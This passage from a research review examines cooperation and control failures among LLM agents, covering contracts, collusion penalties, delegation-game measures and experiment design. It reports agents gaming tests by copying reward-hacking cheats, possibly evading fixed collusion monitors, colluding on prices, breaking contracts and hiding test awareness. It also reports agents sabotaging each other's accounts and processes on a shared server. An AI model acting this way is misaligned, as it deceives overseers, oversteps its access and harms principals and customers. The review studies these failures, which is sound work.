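A contract can also raise the group's total while one agent agrees to give up more than its share, leaving its principal with a bad result. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point that everyone gets when all defect. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 that everyone gets when all cooperate. Claude's figure varied widely between the three repetitions.

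### Rules against harmful cooperation

A contract that fines whoever undercuts the other would also suit two sellers who want to keep prices high. To protect customers, the rules would have to make cooperation between those sellers less attractive.

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested such rules in a market where two firms each made the same two products. The firms' agents chose how much to produce, and total output determined the prices. The agents could not communicate directly, but they could divide the market by each specialising in one product.

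The researchers compared three conditions. In the first, the agents sought profit. In the second, their prompts also banned collusion. In the third, a program checked the firms' output for signs of market division and could issue a warning, then a fine, then a temporary suspension. Fines took 35%, 75% or 100% of a firm's profit for the round, with a minimum of $200. Firms could earn credits towards a lower penalty by returning to competition.

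Penalties should deter a firm that cares only about profit if

pS ≥ Δπ,

where Δπ is the extra profit per round from dividing the market, p is the chance that the evidence triggers a penalty, and S is the expected cost of that penalty. If collusion earns an extra $100 and the chance of a penalty is 25%, the penalty has to cost at least $400.

The table shows results from 90 runs per condition. The scale goes from 0, no sign of collusion, to 4, severe collusion.

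| | No rules | Written ban | Monitoring and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |

The ban made no reliable difference, and GPT-5 Mini's average score rose from 2.9 to 3.6 under it. Monitoring and penalties lowered the score for all six pairings of models, including pairs from different companies.

This is good evidence that enforcement can change what agents do when a written rule does not, but the threat of penalties alone did not make them comply. The program imposed 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs involved at least one warning or penalty. Agents under enforcement also received a notice every round about their status and how to improve it, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the fines from that of the feedback.

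The program also checked for the same patterns the researchers used to score collusion, concentration and specialisation. Agents could therefore have improved their scores by avoiding those patterns while finding another way to limit competition. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds. Their main results describe how the firms divided production, which is only indirect evidence of what customers gained.

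*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) tested a small DeepSeek model in the two-firm pricing market. The model charged 1.67 on average when told to maximise profit. When the prompt also told it to avoid collusion, it charged 1.90, close to the monopoly price of about 1.92. Its profits fell, so the instruction seems to have disrupted its pricing rather than made it better at colluding. Garra found that adding a third seller with random prices lowered prices more than financial penalties did. A regulator may therefore lower prices more by making it easier for new sellers to enter a market than by telling existing ones to compete.

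### When nobody enforces the contract

In *CoopEval*, the program makes the payments, so an agent cannot sign a contract and then refuse to pay. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) removed this guarantee. Its agents negotiated supply contracts, such as one between a caterer and a customer. In a separate test, agents carried out ready-made contracts over 11 weeks of alternating payments and deliveries. They could break a contract at any time, and the only goal in their prompt was to maximise their own payoff.

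Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol broke contracts with partners that would have honoured them. This happened in 16 to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. The rate was highest for GPT-5.6 Sol as a customer, which typically withheld the last payment once all the goods had arrived. It earned 366 points on average, while a program that honoured the contract unless its partner broke it first earned 344. The agents kept breaking contracts even when the terms were easy to meet, so difficulty was not the main cause.

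Telling the agents not to break a contract first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, cut the rate of breach to between 3 and 13%. These few sentences in the prompt worked much better than the written ban on collusion, possibly because withholding an agreed payment is an obvious breach, whereas agents can gradually come to divide a market through ordinary production decisions. But honouring contracts lowered the agents' earnings, so the people they act for would have a reason to leave the sentences out.

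Enforcing a contract also requires deciding what it covers. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents crossed a board by paying coloured chips. An agent could promise to pay for its partner's later moves, but without a contract, agents broke about a third of those promises. On boards where each agent needed the other's chips, both reached the goal 61% of the time without a contract and 79% of the time when a program carried one out. When the contract stayed in ordinary language and another model interpreted it, the rate was 46%.

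The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of moves, usually too few to reach the goal. Agents with the ordinary-language contract were less willing to trade for the other moves they needed, often because they thought the contract already provided enough. All the models were from 2025 and played only with copies of themselves, so stronger agents might notice when a contract covers too little. Still, an enforceable promise can do harm if agents rely on it for more than it covers.

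### What else the mechanisms assume

A mediator has to be trustworthy. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) describes a simulated market in which 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents each produced one good and needed two others. An agent could accept a partner's goods and deliver nothing in return. Of eight sets of rules, including reputation, contracts and fines, mediation held up best as disruptive agents joined. Ng and Shen then rewrote the attackers' prompts several times to make them more effective. The strongest attack lowered honest agents' payoffs by 13.3%, but the market kept working. But the mediator was part of the simulation and always followed its published plan. A real mediator would probably be a company or another AI system, which could make mistakes or favour one side.

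Repetition and reputation also work only if agents can see what others did. In *CoopEval*, the records are always correct. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) describes earlier theoretical work by Hilbe and colleagues, who found that some reputation rules become unstable when observations are private, noisy and incomplete. For example, an agent that sees a punishment but not the theft that prompted it may mistake the punisher for a thief and punish it in turn.

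*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) finds that public gossip can sustain cooperation among agents that give to constantly changing partners who can never repay them. But gossip helps only if agents can tell accurate reports from false ones.

Finally, the agents have to know what an outcome is worth to their principals, because even perfect enforcement of a contract doesn't correct an agent's mistake about that value. In the prisoner's dilemma above, cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the other player 2. Suppose cooperation means sharing a customer list, and an agent counts the cost to its principal as 1 when it is really 4. The agent signs the contract expecting its principal to end with 2 points, but the principal ends with −1, compared with 1 if both agents had defected.

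## Can the experiments tell a control failure from a cooperation failure?

Most of the experiments can detect only one of the two failures. To tell them apart, a researcher has to know what each principal wants, what each agent is trying to achieve, and what the agents could have achieved together. Many of the shared-resource experiments have no principals, and researchers can't directly observe what a language model is trying to achieve.

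### The cars' payoffs and the passengers' payoffs

Sourbut and colleagues built their theory on what they call delegation games, which have one payoff table for the agents and another for their principals. Each principal has exactly one agent, and only the agents act. In their example of the autobahn and the beach road, the payoffs given earlier belong to the cars, and the passengers have their own.

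| | Cars' payoffs (first, second) | Passengers' payoffs (first, second) |
|---|---|---|
| Both take the autobahn | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| First autobahn, second beach road | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| First beach road, second autobahn | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Both take the beach road | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

If each car does the best it can by its own payoffs, both take the autobahn, and the passengers get 5 in total when they could have had 10. The cars would also have done better by splitting up, which suggests a cooperation failure. But the loss also depends on the first car not sharing its passenger's liking for the view. If it did, it would take the beach road, the second car would stay on the autobahn, and the passengers would lose nothing.

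Better cooperation between the cars is a less reliable remedy, because the cars' own payoffs total 8 whichever of them takes the beach road. The passengers get 10 if the first car takes it and 6 if the second does.

### Measuring alignment and capability

Sourbut and colleagues divide both control and cooperation into alignment (whether the players want similar things) and capability (how well they pursue what they want). This gives four measures, each ranging from 0 to 1.

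Individual alignment compares an agent's preferences with its principal's. Payoffs in dollars and payoffs in cents can express the same preferences, so the method first puts every list of payoffs u on a common scale:

v = (u − c) / ‖u − c‖,

where c is a central value, such as the average payoff, and ‖ ‖ measures the size of a list of numbers. If v is the agent's list and v̂ the principal's, then

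IA = 1 − ½ ‖v̂ − v‖.

Identical preferences score 1 and opposite preferences score 0. In the worked example, the first car scores 1/3 and the second 5/6.

Individual capability measures how well an agent does by its own aims, given what the others do. It amounts to

IC = (achieved − worst possible) / (best possible − worst possible).

When both cars take the autobahn, each scores 1, the difference between the 3 it gets and the 2 it would get on the beach road. The first car makes no mistakes in pursuing its aim, but the aim is wrong.

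Collective alignment compares each agent with an imaginary one that wants the highest total for the group:

CA = 1 − Σ (m_i / Σm_j) · ‖μ − v_i‖.

Here m_i is the strength of agent i's preferences, and μ is the average of the agents' lists, weighted by that strength. The cars score 1/3 because each prefers to have the autobahn to itself.

Collective capability is how much of the possible gain from cooperation the agents achieve:

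CC = (w − w_ε) / (w* − w₀).

The agents' actual welfare is w, and the most they could reach is w*. Welfare in the worst outcome where no agent could gain by changing only its own choice is w₀. For agents that make mistakes of size ε, w_ε is welfare in the worst outcome consistent with those mistakes. The cars make no mistakes, so w_ε and w₀ are both 6, and w* is 8. A traffic jam scores 0, splitting up scores 1, and an average total welfare of 7 scores 0.5.

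### How much the principals can lose

Sourbut and colleagues prove an upper limit on the principals' loss. Let L be the average loss per principal, compared with the best outcome the agents could have produced for them, and let each w now stand for an average per agent. Then

L ≤ (4K/n) · Σ m̂_i (1 − IA_i) + r · [(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w* − w₀)] + R.

Here n is the number of principals, m̂_i is how strongly principal i cares about the outcome, and K depends on how one measures the distance between preferences. The term with IA grows as the agents' aims move away from their principals'. Inside the square brackets, w₀ − w_ε is the damage that individual mistakes can do, and the rest is the damage from failing to cooperate. The factor r converts the agents' payoffs into the principals'.

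The remainder R is there because agents may weigh their principals' interests wrongly against each other. Suppose two agents have to decide whose principal gets a parking space. The space is worth $50 to one principal and $5 to the other, but each agent counts it as 10 points. Each agent wants exactly what its own principal wants, and together they get 10 points either way. If the space goes to the principal who values it at $5, though, the principals together get $45 less than they could have.

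Even full cooperation cannot give everyone their favourite outcome when the agents want different things. If w₊ is the average payoff when every agent gets its favourite outcome, then

w₊ − w* ≤ (K/n) · Σ m_i (1 − CA).

In total, the cars would ideally get 12, with each alone on the autobahn, but the best they can actually do is 8.

Neither good control nor similar preferences guarantee a good outcome. Sourbut and colleagues prove that in a prisoner's dilemma with perfectly aligned and individually capable agents, the loss can be arbitrarily close to the full difference between the ideal and worst outcomes. In a traveller's dilemma with numbers up to 100 instead of 5, the players have similar preferences, since both mainly want high numbers and care little about the small bonus for undercutting. Undercutting still leads them to the lowest number. As the range of numbers grows, collective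 alignment approaches 1 while the loss approaches its maximum.

Sourbut and colleagues also simulated small random games, where the principals' welfare depended more on alignment than on capability. They attribute this to how easy it is to coordinate in a game with about ten outcomes, so alignment may not matter more than capability in a market with hundreds of traders.

The formula puts an upper limit on the loss, but it does not show how much of an actual loss comes from control failure and how much from cooperation failure. When two agents cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma out of habit, the limit may be high because their aims differ a lot from their principals', even though the principals together lose nothing.

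### One move, two explanations

When one of these habitual cooperators plays against another, its move is consistent with either low capability or imperfect alignment. With the payoffs used earlier, it earns its principal 2 when it could have earned 3. If the agent wants what its principal wants, it chose the worse of its two options, so its individual capability is 0. If it likes cooperating for its own sake, it got what it wanted, so its capability is 1 and its alignment is below 1.

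In simulations, Sourbut and colleagues found alignment much easier to estimate than capability. But their data included the agents' payoffs as well as the principals'. Nobody has a list of a language model's own payoffs, so a researcher has to infer the model's aims from its choices and written explanations.

Capability is hard to estimate because it depends on outcomes that never happened. If a group always overfishes, its records don't show what it would have caught if it had fished sustainably. Sourbut and colleagues' solution relies on observing agents both alone and together.

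Huynh and colleagues' collective-risk game comes close to testing an agent alone, because its partners are scripted. With three possible payments in each of ten rounds, an agent has 59,049 possible sequences of moves, and the researchers checked them all to find the best. The models played perfectly in 186 of 1,000 games, but in all 186 the best play was to pay the fair share, which the models tended to do anyway. So even a perfect score in one situation is weak evidence of capability.

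An agent with the right aims and enough skill can still fail its principal if it lacks information. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) takes this point from economics, where gaps in information can make an agent act against its principal's wishes even when the two have identical incentives. The duplicate snowboard in Project Deal may be an example. A longer interview might have prevented that purchase, but a more capable model with the same information might not have.

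### Missing principals and identical goals

Suppose five agents empty the fishing lake in the first month and catch 20 tons each. If each acts for a firm that will fish there all year, every firm has lost 100 tons. If each acts for a firm that closes at the end of the month, 20 tons is the best possible result, and leaving half the fish in the lake would have been a mistake.

Piatti and colleagues' prompt sets a goal of income over many months, which rules out the closing firm. But it does not mention anyone who wants the lake preserved for its own sake, or who would accept a smaller catch for a fairer division. Curvo and colleagues say the agents must balance their own goals against a collective goal of sustainability. That collective goal is the experimenters' own, so an agent that ignores it does not betray any principal.

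The used-car experiment has real principals, but they all have the same goal. The slides for *Agentic Interactions* describe the participants as "endowed" with preferences, because their bonus depended only on how much their agents gained. Earnings in this experiment can therefore measure how well an agent represents its principal.

However, the bonus also sets the participants' goals for them. One employee in Project Deal told Anthropic's interviewer that it was important to seem nice and not like a haggler, because the buyers and sellers were colleagues. In the car market, an agent that gave up $500 to be pleasant would count as badly instructed. Every negotiation there also has the same $4,000 to divide, so the experiment can't show how agents behave when their principals' goals clash more or less.

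### What each design can detect

The table applies the same questions to the main experiments.

| Experiment | Principal | What the researchers varied | Failure it can detect | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piatti and colleagues: fishing lake | None; the agent plays a fisherman | Model, story, conversation, a selfish newcomer | Joint overuse; poor planning for the stated goal | Betrayal of anyone's wishes |
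| Guo and colleagues: river and orchard | None; only the agent's own score counts | Model, partners, hidden rules | Joint loss; poor use of what the agent has learned | Whether a cleaner or a free-rider goes against a principal's wishes |
| Huynh and colleagues: collective risk | None; one version states a selfish goal | Risk, partners, wording | Missed targets; waste, where the prompt states a goal | Disobedience, where it states none |
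| Willis and colleagues: imitation | Simulated users who choose an attitude | Attitude, model, group size | Joint loss from selfish instructions; weakly followed instructions | What an altruistic user would call a good result |
| *Agentic Interactions*: used car | Real people with one assigned goal | Instructions, opponent | Poor representation; missed deals | Effects of different or more strongly opposed goals |
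| Anthropic: Project Deal | Real people with their own wishes | Model | Worse prices; unwanted purchases | The most the whole group could have gained |
| Zhu and colleagues: consumer bargaining | Fictional buyers and sellers | Model, budget | Broken limits; missed deals | Wishes left out of the prompt |
| Fish and colleagues: pricing | Fictional firms that want profit | Wording of the prompt, model | Prices above the competitive level | Whether an owner would approve of them |
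| *CoopEval*: four mechanisms | None; the agent maximises its points | Rules, model | Cooperation failures that new rules can repair | Betrayal of anyone's wishes |

In an experiment without principals, nobody can say whether the agent had the right goal. The simulation by Willis and colleagues does record what each user asked for, but it measures success only by that user's earnings. Someone who asks for an altruistic agent presumably accepts earning less. The agent that follows this instruction best may therefore look like the worst representative, and its user may switch to a selfish one.

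### Three cases with more than one verdict

When the collective-risk game has no risk, paying nothing is best for each player and for the group. All six players can get their favourite outcome at once, so conflicting interests can't explain a loss. If six agents each pay 20 units on behalf of principals who want money, the whole 120-unit loss is a control failure.

But Huynh and colleagues' basic prompt states no goal, so an agent that makes the same payments under it isn't disobeying anyone. The missing goal probably explains much of what Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite paid, since both almost stopped paying when the prompt stated a selfish goal.

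Grok 4.20 kept paying nearly everything, which clearly fails the stated goal. It may have pursued a different goal or misunderstood which choice earned more. The researchers quizzed the models on this but left out the zero-risk case, where a wrong answer would have been most revealing.

In Guo and colleagues' mixed group, Claude's agent kept cleaning the river and wrote in its notes, "My best role is clearing G0" (the palest green waste). For a principal who wants apples, this was a control failure only if less cleaning would have brought the agent more of them. That is harder to judge than with the scripted partners, because a trial has up to 400 moves and the other agents react, so nobody can check every alternative. For a town that wants a clean river, Claude's agent did well and the free-riders failed.

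The free-riders' conduct also has two explanations. One GPT-6-Sol agent cleaned nothing in its first two trials, ate 10 apples and then 15, and planned to let the others clean while it harvested. This seems to have been good for its own score, and when many agents reason this way, the group has a cooperation failure. But Guo and colleagues point out that agents see only their own apples and may not realise how much the harvest depends on cleaning. An agent that stops cleaning for this reason may be lowering its own score by mistake, which is a control failure. Both explanations fit the cases where cleaning and earnings fell together.

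Sellers' agents that keep prices high appear to succeed by the formulas above. The four Claude agents in Lee's pricing study scored 0.79 on a profit scale that has almost the same form as collective capability, so they cooperated well by this standard. If customers also count as principals, the high prices are a failure, because customers lose more than the sellers gain. The theory does not cover these customers in its current form, because it gives every principal an agent that acts, and the customers in these experiments are only a formula for demand.

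The sellers' agents may also have failed their own firms. An owner who fears a fine for collusion would not want the high price, however profitable, but Fish and colleagues' prompts mention only profit. An agent may also have lost its firm money by never undercutting its rivals, depending on how they would have responded. Forcing an agent to cut its price, as Tran and Yu did, can show that response.

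### An experiment that could separate the failures

A better experiment would vary the agents' loyalty and the rules independently, and let the principals judge the results. Before the agents start, each principal would privately rank the possible outcomes, considering things such as speed, fairness and how the other side will feel. Afterwards, the principals would rank the actual results without knowing which agents produced them. Anthropic did something similar at the end of Project Deal, when it asked participants to rank their results from the four markets. Of the 69 participants, 61 reached those questions.

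Spending records alone can't show whether an agent disobeyed its principal. In Project Deal, an employee told their agent to buy itself something for under $5, and it offered $3 of the employee's money for 19 ping-pong balls. Without the instruction, a record of that offer would look like an agent taking its principal's money without permission.

The faithful agents would receive their principals' stated preferences, and the unfaithful ones would receive a different aim. A third group would receive the stated preferences but run on a weaker model, to separate the effect of aims from that of skill. The researchers would first test every agent in a task where interests can't clash, such as the collective-risk game without risk, to check that the faithful agents are faithful. Each group would then play under rules that reward defection and under rules that support cooperation, such as enforceable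 contracts.

Parts of this design already exist. *CoopEval* varied the rules, and Project Deal varied the agents. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) uses eight families of scenarios, ranging from shared to opposed interests. In one of the cooperative families, a lead agent on a legal case has to get documents from two to four specialist agents. Some prompts name the colleague who holds the missing document and others don't. If the team fails in this family, opposed interests cannot be the reason. The paper varies how far interests conflict, but a full crossed design would also vary whether each agent is loyal.

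Crossing the two factors matters because their combined loss may not equal the sum of their separate losses. In an invented example, two firms fish the same lake, and their owners have said what each outcome is worth to them. If both agents hold back, each owner gets $10,000. If both overfish, each gets $4,000. If only one overfishes, its owner gets $12,000 and the other gets $2,000. The table shows the owners' combined result.

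| Both agents | No agreement possible | Enforceable agreement possible |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful to their owners | $8,000 | $20,000 |
| Want the largest catch this season | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Hold back out of habit | $20,000 | $20,000 |

Faithful agents overfish when they can't make an agreement, and the resulting $12,000 loss is purely a cooperation failure. The same loss is purely a control failure when an agreement is possible but the agents refuse to sign a limit because they want the largest catch.

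Now suppose the agents want the largest catch and no agreement is possible. Replacing them with faithful agents gains nothing, because faithful agents also overfish without an agreement. Allowing agreements gains nothing either, because the original agents won't sign. Doing both gains the full $12,000. A researcher who tested each remedy separately would conclude that neither works. Because the gain requires both, there is no sensible way to divide the loss between control and cooperation.

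Agents that hold back out of habit hide the problem with the rules, as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma. If the owners switch to more obedient agents but still have no way to make an agreement, they lose $12,000.

When a faithful agent is paired with one that holds back out of habit, the faithful agent overfishes, and its owner gets $12,000 while the other owner gets $2,000. Allowing agreements works perfectly for two faithful agents but may not help here, because a faithful agent that knows its partner will hold back anyway has no reason to sign an agreement that would cut its owner's result to $10,000. The experiment should therefore include mixed pairs like this one and report each owner's result as well as the total.

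If results vary equally in every cell, estimating how much a rule's effect depends on the agents takes twice as many runs per cell as comparing two cells to the same precision. With only three to five runs per model, as in the lake, river and orchard experiments, a crossed experiment would detect this dependence only if it were very large.

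## How far do the findings carry over to agents in real use?

Even a perfectly controlled experiment shows only how certain agents behaved in one situation. Agents in real use will face different partners and stakes, and most will run on newer models. When researchers changed these conditions, specific results such as a model's cooperation rate often changed a lot. Some broader findings have held up better, for example that groups of agents overuse shared resources and that sellers' agents can keep prices high without being told to collude.

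### Unfamiliar situations and partners

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest in which entrants spent two months improving their agents on published scenarios. The organisers then tested the agents in 14 new scenarios that had been kept secret. The contest had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. Every agent ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, so entrants could change only the program around the model, such as its memory or calculations.

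There were five kinds of scenario. Merchants haggle over fruit, friends who like different pubs try to end up in the same one, and two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders. Workers decide whether to strike, which costs a striker wages but can win a raise for everyone. Contestants on a reality show play short games such as the prisoner's dilemma. In some tests, copies of the entrant's agent made up most of the group, which showed whether a few uncooperative players could undermine them. In others, the agent was in the minority and had to fit in with the group's existing habits.

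The agents averaged 0.43 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best). Only five did clearly better than a baseline called the rational agent. Smith and colleagues describe moderate success in negotiation and much more trouble where agents had to persuade others or enforce a norm. The contrast is less sharp in their statistics. The average agent scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower when a situation called for negotiation, and the drop was in the same range for persuasion, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour.

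An agent that did well with one set of partners did not necessarily do well with another. The agent that ranked first in the new scenarios came last of six when the best entries and the baseline played each other. Other ways of counting the same games put it fourth.

Gemma 2 9B is now a weak model, and it sometimes produced text unrelated to the task, so the low scores are weak evidence about current agents. But several entrants reported that their agents had scored much higher on the published scenarios than on the secret ones, which suggests they had tuned the agents too closely to the published ones. A company that tunes a bargaining agent against its own test opponents runs the same risk, however strong the model is.

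In many other experiments, a model plays only with copies of itself rather than with unfamiliar partners, and copies tend to make the same choice. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a software project in which 18 of 30 agents gave their version of the code the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could talk all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time. Anthropic expects more variety in real use, because agents will have different backgrounds and will not all run on Claude. Real groups may therefore be less likely to all make the same mistake at once, but they may also find it harder to share a good habit. In the collective-risk game, for example, a single Qwen agent made most of the Gemini groups miss their target.

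### Copying a teammate's cheat

Partners can also change how an agent behaves. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents on programming problems that each contained one faulty test, which correct code could not pass. The instructions told agents to report a task they could not complete and forbade code that merely produced the test's expected answer.

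GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. Vaid then put it in teams with a shared record of each member's submissions. Among agents that saw in the record that a teammate's cheating submission had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In one experiment, agents copied cheats even after an AI reviewer had rejected them. The reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as a kind of permission. In support of this, agents working alone with an empty record cheated in 30 of 68 cases when their instructions mentioned that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 for team agents whose instructions left this out. A visible cheat also shows agents how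 to pass the test, which may explain why they copied rejected ones.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. On the first of two problems, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, the share was 12% after three rounds. Cheating did not spread on the second problem, where none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

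The models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid mentions a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so which model best resists copying cheats may depend on the task.

The agents in Vaid's experiments were teammates with no conflict of interest, and an agent that copied a cheat took nothing from the others. In a market, an agent that sees a rival profit from breaking a promise might do the same, or it might refuse to deal with that rival again. The experiments can't show which is more likely, but they suggest that good behaviour by an agent tested alone is weak evidence of how it will behave in a group.

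### The same game in other numbers and languages

Changing a few words altered how much agents paid in the collective-risk game and what they charged in the pricing experiments. Changing the numbers can also alter behavior, even when the incentives stay the same. Multiplying every payoff in a prisoner's dilemma by ten does not change the incentives, so a player who cares only about payoffs should behave as before.

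*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 10,000 ten-round games between copies of the same model. The prompt described a criminal interrogation and told each player to keep its total penalty low. In the basic version, each player's penalty was 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 0 and the other player got 10. The researchers multiplied these penalties by ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000. They also told each player either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish".

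The first column below shows the lowest and highest cooperation rates across the ten factors. The other two show a model's cooperation rate as a "cooperative" player minus its rate as a "selfish" one, in percentage points. A negative number means the selfish player cooperated more often.

| Model | Cooperation, lowest to highest | Persona effect, no penalty above 1 | Persona effect, larger penalties |
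|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37–45% | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44–68% | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68–87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3-235B | 40–49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27–91% | −44 | −30 |

Grok mostly defected when the numbers were tiny and mostly cooperated when they were ordinary. A company might cause a similar change by accident, since a six-cent loss can be written in a prompt as 6 cents or $0.06. The average across all five models changed by only 15 points, because some models became more cooperative and others less.

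The persona results matter for anyone who hopes to control an agent with a word or two. With tiny penalties, all five models cooperated more when told to be selfish. The interrogation story may partly explain this, because a "cooperative" suspect is usually one who talks to the police. But it would not explain why Claude and Gemini showed the opposite pattern when the penalties grew. Han and colleagues consider several other causes, such as the rarity of small fractions in the text models learn from, but their experiment could not tell which was responsible.

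The models played the games in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. For every model, the factor mattered about twice as much in the most sensitive language as in the least sensitive one. Language itself may not have caused the difference, because the Chinese and Arabic prompts described penalties but told the players to maximise a reward. The other three prompts did not contain this contradiction.

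Most of the large shifts happened when the payoffs were small numbers, and larger numbers had no consistent effect, so a developer could avoid much of the problem by testing an agent with the amounts it will handle. The result is also less of a problem for comparisons between conditions than for the cooperation rates themselves. *CoopEval*, for example, found more cooperation with contracts than without, and the payoffs were the same in both cases.

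The choice of model may matter more than any of this. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) tested models on the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of a pot, which ends the game, or pass and let the pot grow. Behaviour varied more from model to model than with the game or the prompt. At most points in the game, GPT-5.4 Nano took the larger share almost every time, as a perfectly selfish player would. But it passed a short test of the rules less than 23% of the time, mainly because it nearly always failed the same question, so it may not have fully understood the game.

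### Newer models

Affonso found that GPT-5.4, which is later and larger than GPT-5 Nano, cooperated 48% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, so OpenAI's models did not keep becoming less cooperative after Nano. Size seems to matter for Anthropic's models too. The cheap Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time and the larger models about 70%. Huynh, Willis, Lee, Han and their colleagues all used Claude Haiku 4.5, so their results for Claude may not apply to the larger models companies might choose for important negotiations.

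Behaviour varied much less in games where players gain by coordinating, with all 25 models in Affonso's study scoring between 0.62 and 0.85. Findings about coordination may therefore hold for longer than findings about generosity. How often a model cooperated was largely unrelated to how much it demanded in bargaining.

The evidence on pricing now includes several generations of models. In a 2026 Anthropic experiment, three to eight agents sold goods that cost each of them the same amount. When the agents could talk privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they couldn't, they used public listings to match each other's prices to the penny. The private agreements are clear collusion, but the matching prices are weaker evidence of it, because sellers with identical costs would also end up at the same price if they competed fiercely.

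The table compares early results with the nearest later evidence, which often comes from a different game.

| Finding | Earlier models | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| Groups overuse a shared resource | Most models of 2024 emptied the fishing lake | All eight models of 2026 stripped the harder orchard |
| Sellers' agents charge more than the competitive price | GPT-4 did so | GPT-5.2 and several cheaper models did too |
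| Reasoning makes models less cooperative | GPT-4o cooperated much more than o1 | Affonso found no consistent effect |
| Contracts restore cooperation | They worked for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 when a program enforced them | Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol broke contracts that nobody enforced |

Results on shopping agents are the most likely to be out of date. The agents that took the first offer, preferred products in the top row or exceeded a buyer's budget all ran on models from 2025 or earlier. These mistakes mostly reflect a lack of skill, so newer models may make them less often. Greater skill alone would not remove the incentive to overfish or keep prices high.

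### Agents that know they are playing a game

Models sometimes recognise that they are taking a test. Anthropic reports that its model Mythos 5 does so at significant rates and does not always put this awareness into words. A researcher who searches an agent's written reasoning for signs of suspicion will therefore miss some cases.

Prompts like the one about five fishermen and a lake plainly describe a game, often a famous one, so an agent can recognise it without being suspicious. This matters if it changes the agent's choice. Recognising the game could make an agent more generous, if it takes the game for a test of character, or more ruthless, if it treats ruthlessness as part of the game, as honest people treat bluffing in poker. GPT-4o cooperated far more in Backmann and colleagues' business stories than in the same games without a story, which fits the second possibility, but the stories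 also gave it ethical reasons to cooperate.

Researchers can more easily test whether a model is repeating training text about a famous game. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) does this with four versions of each game: the standard one, one with a new story, one with a new story and new numbers, and one with payoffs changed so that people's usual behaviour no longer benefits the player.

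One of its games is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. Normally, both get nothing after a rejection. In the fourth version, the responder gets 40 points for rejecting, so it should reject any offer below 40. An agent that accepts 30 may be relying on what it learned about the standard game. The test works only if the proposer, which is the same model, offers less than 40.

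When agents recognise a game, this distorts a comparison between two sets of rules less than it distorts the cooperation rates themselves. If recognition raises cooperation by ten points both with and without contracts, the measured effect of contracts is still correct. The comparison would be wrong only if agents reacted differently in the two conditions, for example because the contract made the test more obvious.

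### Conflicts on a real computer

Another way around the problem is to put agents in a conflict that looks like ordinary work. Anthropic did this after seeing similar behaviour in real use. Three copies of a Claude model had access to the same server, and each was told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. At first, none knew about the others.

Every model Anthropic tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose, and began to sabotage them. Agents disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that kept shutting down the others' programs, and disguised their own code as someone else's. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended by force or were still unresolved after four hours. With Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, although in some, one agent had locked the others out first.

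Anthropic describes agents that apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a person to step in. That was probably the best they could do, because no agreement among them could satisfy three contradictory orders. Before that, they had failed to cooperate, but they had also followed their instructions too literally, since few employers would want an agent to attack a colleague's work to finish a task.

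One agent, running on Mythos Preview, wrote that locking out the others was "potentially harmful to real colleagues", so it was at least reasoning as though the conflict were real. The test is still more extreme than most workplaces, where agents would often run on different models and might not have the power to lock each other out.

In a second experiment, agents sent jobs to a computer system that could handle only a limited number. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times per second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. The agents' behavior resembles that of the crawlers that took small websites offline, and it suggests that a shared resource can fail in practice much as it does in the simple games.

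### Evidence from real transactions

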